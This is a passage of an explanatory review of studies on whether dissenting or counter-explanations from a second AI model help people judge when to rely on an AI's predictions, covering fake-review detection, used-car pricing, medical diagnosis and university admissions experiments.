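### What the unchanged accuracy means

After the main study, Reingold and colleagues gave the same 20 reviews to 45 people with no AI help. These people were 61% accurate, and none of the four AI conditions had significantly different accuracy. This isn't surprising, because f was right on only 60% of these reviews, so people who always followed it would have scored about the same as people who ignored it.

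Agreement with f did vary. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.34 between f and participants who saw a single explanation, and 0.115 between f and those who had no AI help. If f used the two labels about equally often, these figures correspond to agreement on about 67% and 56% of the reviews. Participants in the dissenting condition agreed with f about as much as those who had no AI help, and the two groups differed significantly on only one review when compared question by question.

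On these reviews, the dissenting explanation roughly cancelled f's influence. Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had started rejecting f's correct predictions, accuracy would have fallen. That is true if they rejected only correct predictions, but they may have become less willing to follow f whether it was right or wrong, which would hardly have shown up in this experiment.

Suppose a dissenting explanation makes people 15 percentage points less likely to follow f on every review, right or wrong. They gain 15 points of accuracy on the 40% of reviews that f got wrong and lose 15 points on the 60% it got right. The net change is

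0.40 × 15 − 0.60 × 15 = −3 points.

That is less than one review in 20. Reingold and colleagues report an accuracy of 61% ± 1.7 points for the group without AI. If the 1.7 is a standard error, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the experiment would usually miss a drop of three points. It therefore can't show whether people became better at spotting f's mistakes or just trusted f less.

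This was hard to avoid because a study of dissent between two models needs reviews on which they disagree, and f tends to make more mistakes on those. Reingold and colleagues recommend that future studies use a stronger reference model and more examples, so that f is more accurate than people even on the reviews in the study.

### Natural dissent and dissent made to order

The neural network in the user study disagreed with f on 10% of the test reviews because the two models had learned different things. Local disagreement produces a model that disagrees with f on whichever review someone picks. People would see the same line about another model in both cases, but it should affect their view of f very differently.

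Each disagreement is either a correction or a new error by g, so g's lead over f in accuracy is the share of corrections minus the share of new errors. It follows that

share of disagreements where f is wrong = ½ + (Acc(g) − Acc(f)) / 2δ,

where Acc is test accuracy and δ is the share of reviews on which the models disagree. If g is exactly as accurate as f, f is wrong on half of their disagreements, however similar or different the models are.

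The unpenalised network from the global experiments shows this with real data. It was slightly more accurate than f. On average, the two disagreed on 27.7 reviews, and f was wrong on 15.2 of them (55%). In the second unpenalised run, which used larger batches and had lower accuracy, f was wrong on 39% of the disagreements. Both figures are far above f's overall error rate of 12%, so someone who learns that an independently trained network disagrees with f on a review has good reason to check that review more carefully.

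*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) treats the general case of several AI advisers voting on a question. In its base model, the size of the majority is evidence, so a narrow split is a reason for doubt even if following the majority is still the best choice.

This only works if the advisers' votes depend on the case. A procedure that can contradict f on any review will do so whether f is right or wrong. f is then wrong on 12% of the reviews with dissent, the same rate as among all reviews, so the existence of dissent gives no information about whether f made a mistake.

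If someone picks a review x and then trains g to disagree with f about it, the chance that f is wrong about x is still 12%. The formula above applies to this g too, so across all the reviews on which f and an equally accurate g disagree, g is right half the time. But x is not a random choice from those reviews. A person who reads that an equally accurate model disagrees with f would reasonably conclude that the chances are about even, which is correct for an independent model but not for g.

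In practice, the procedures can't flip every review without losing too much accuracy. Reviews near the decision threshold flip most easily, and f probably makes more mistakes there, so a successful flip may be slight evidence that f is wrong. The number of training steps the flip took would be more informative, but a list of highlighted words doesn't include it. Reingold and colleagues don't report how often f was wrong on the reviews that flipped.

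The effect on accuracy can be large. The table repeats the earlier calculation, in which people are 15 points less likely to follow f on every review where they see dissent.

| Reviews on which people see dissent | f wrong | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which the independent network disagreed with f | 55% | +1.5 points |
| The 20 in the user study | 40% | −3 points |
| All test reviews, with dissent made to order | 12% | −11.4 points |

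Dissent improves accuracy overall only if it leads people to reject more of f's wrong predictions than its correct ones. Because f is right on 282 test reviews and wrong on 38, showing dissent on every review helps only if agreement with f drops more than seven times as much where f is wrong as where it is right. On the reviews where the independent network disagreed with f, the drop only has to be about 0.8 times as large, so dissent helps even if it lowers agreement equally for right and wrong predictions.

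So dissenting explanations produced on demand would help only if people found the argument for the wrong label much less convincing than the argument for the right one. Without help, people classify at most 62% of hotel reviews correctly, which gives little reason to think they could judge such arguments well. They might do much better on tasks where they know more or where an argument is easier to check.

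Always presenting the other side may still have merit. A defence lawyer argues for every defendant, so judges don't treat the existence of a defence as evidence of innocence. A decision-support system could likewise tell people that it uses a second model to produce an argument against every prediction f makes, whether or not f is likely to be wrong. That might keep people from wrongly inferring that the chances are even, while leaving them free to weigh the arguments. Participants in the hotel study weren't told this, and the line about another model didn't give either model's accuracy.

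Natural dissent has a drawback too, because people may take its absence as proof that f is right. The unpenalised network agreed with f on about 292 reviews, and f was wrong on about 23 of them. Those 23 reviews are 8% of the ones where the two agreed but 60% of f's mistakes, and people who check only the disputed reviews will miss them.

### Do people treat disagreement as evidence?

The experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation, varying how often the two agreed and whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. The level of agreement significantly affected how much people relied on the first AI, but the supposed source did not. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, a second opinion that disagreed lowered reliance whether or not the AI was correct, a possibility the hotel study could not rule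 out.

Mishra and colleagues studied disagreement that carried no information about errors, as is also the case when a model is trained to flip a chosen prediction. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. For each car, a language model made one assessment from the photographs, another from the technical details and a third from everything together, which served as the AI's advice. Some participants saw only this advice, while others also saw the two partial assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

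| | Advice only | Partial assessments also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: people follow correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: people reject wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: people follow correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: people reject wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong, but seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. The first result confirms the worry that people treat agreement as proof. The second fits less well with the hotel study, where visible dissent clearly lowered agreement with f. One likely reason is that people in the car experiment still received a single overall recommendation, based on both the photographs and the technical details, while people in the hotel study saw two models give opposite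 answers and received no overall recommendation.

Half of the participants in the car experiment also saw written explanations. These raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they rejected (40% without explanations, 38% with them). Overall accuracy improved, but mainly because people followed an AI that was usually right.

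### When an argument is easy to check

Kim and colleagues found that contradictions within an explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Each participant answered eight questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half.

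People agreed with the wrong answer in 83.3% of cases when the explanation was consistent and in 69.7% when it was inconsistent (p = 0.002), so their accuracy on those questions rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. Several participants said they noticed that the Brazil explanation contradicted itself, and one of them put the actual share closer to 50%.

The comparison is limited because the contradictions were not assigned at random. They occurred for three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less plausible anyway. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected correct answers with flawed explanations. Still, the Brazil example is easier to check than a list of highlighted words, because a reader can compare 213 million with 430 million in a few seconds but can't check whether the word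 "luxury" makes a review fake.

Links to sources had a similar advantage. When answers came without an explanation, adding links lowered people's agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised their agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and people opened them only about a quarter of the time when they were available.

### Showing the other side only some of the time

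*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons why an AI's answer might be wrong. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group answered school science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. A simulation produced the AI's answers, which were right 71% of the time in the main version and 64% in an overconfident version.

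Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed counter-explanations, written in advance by GPT-4o, only when a participant's last trust rating was above 8. Compared with no intervention, this lowered overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Each condition had only 20 to 30 participants.

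Showing a counter-explanation every time worked less well. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw one did worse than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations when they always appear. The result is a problem for the idea of hearing both sides in every case, which was the original reason for wanting local disagreement.

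Part of the benefit may be unrelated to the arguments. In a separate test on the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance.

In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulation with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. It answered each science question ten times, and its most frequent answer became the prediction. When a participant's trust was high, the system looked for a run that had reached the other answer and showed its reasoning. If all ten runs agreed, it had no counter-argument to show. This dissent arises naturally within a single model and is more likely when the model is unsure. Overreliance at moments of high trust was 56.4% without the intervention and 42.4% with it.

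Outside an experiment, the system would have to estimate how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the record of earlier answers, and none was good at detecting high or low trust. Natural disagreement between models is easier to measure and could serve as the trigger instead.

### Experts who see only one of two models

So far the evidence comes from short experiments, mostly with non-experts. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a change of model affects real decisions by professionals. They worked with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle, which had 19,545 applications. Two models with similar accuracy, one trained on a single earlier cycle and the other on two, scored every applicant from 1 to 10.

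The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from. This made it possible to compare applicants who received the higher of their two scores with those who received the lower.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed between models, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions, and they rule out effects larger than about one percentage point.

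Still, only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point, which the data are compatible with, would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. A larger gap between the scores did not produce a consistently larger effect. The published breakdown by size of gap has its signs reversed for cases where one model gives the higher score, but correcting them doesn't reveal a trend. Applicants whose higher score was visible did better when the gap was three points and worse when it was five.

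The officers never saw two scores or two explanations, so the study didn't test dissent, but it does bear on who might need a dissenting explanation. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but disregarded modest differences. If they gave it little weight, a dissenting explanation would have had little overreliance to reduce.
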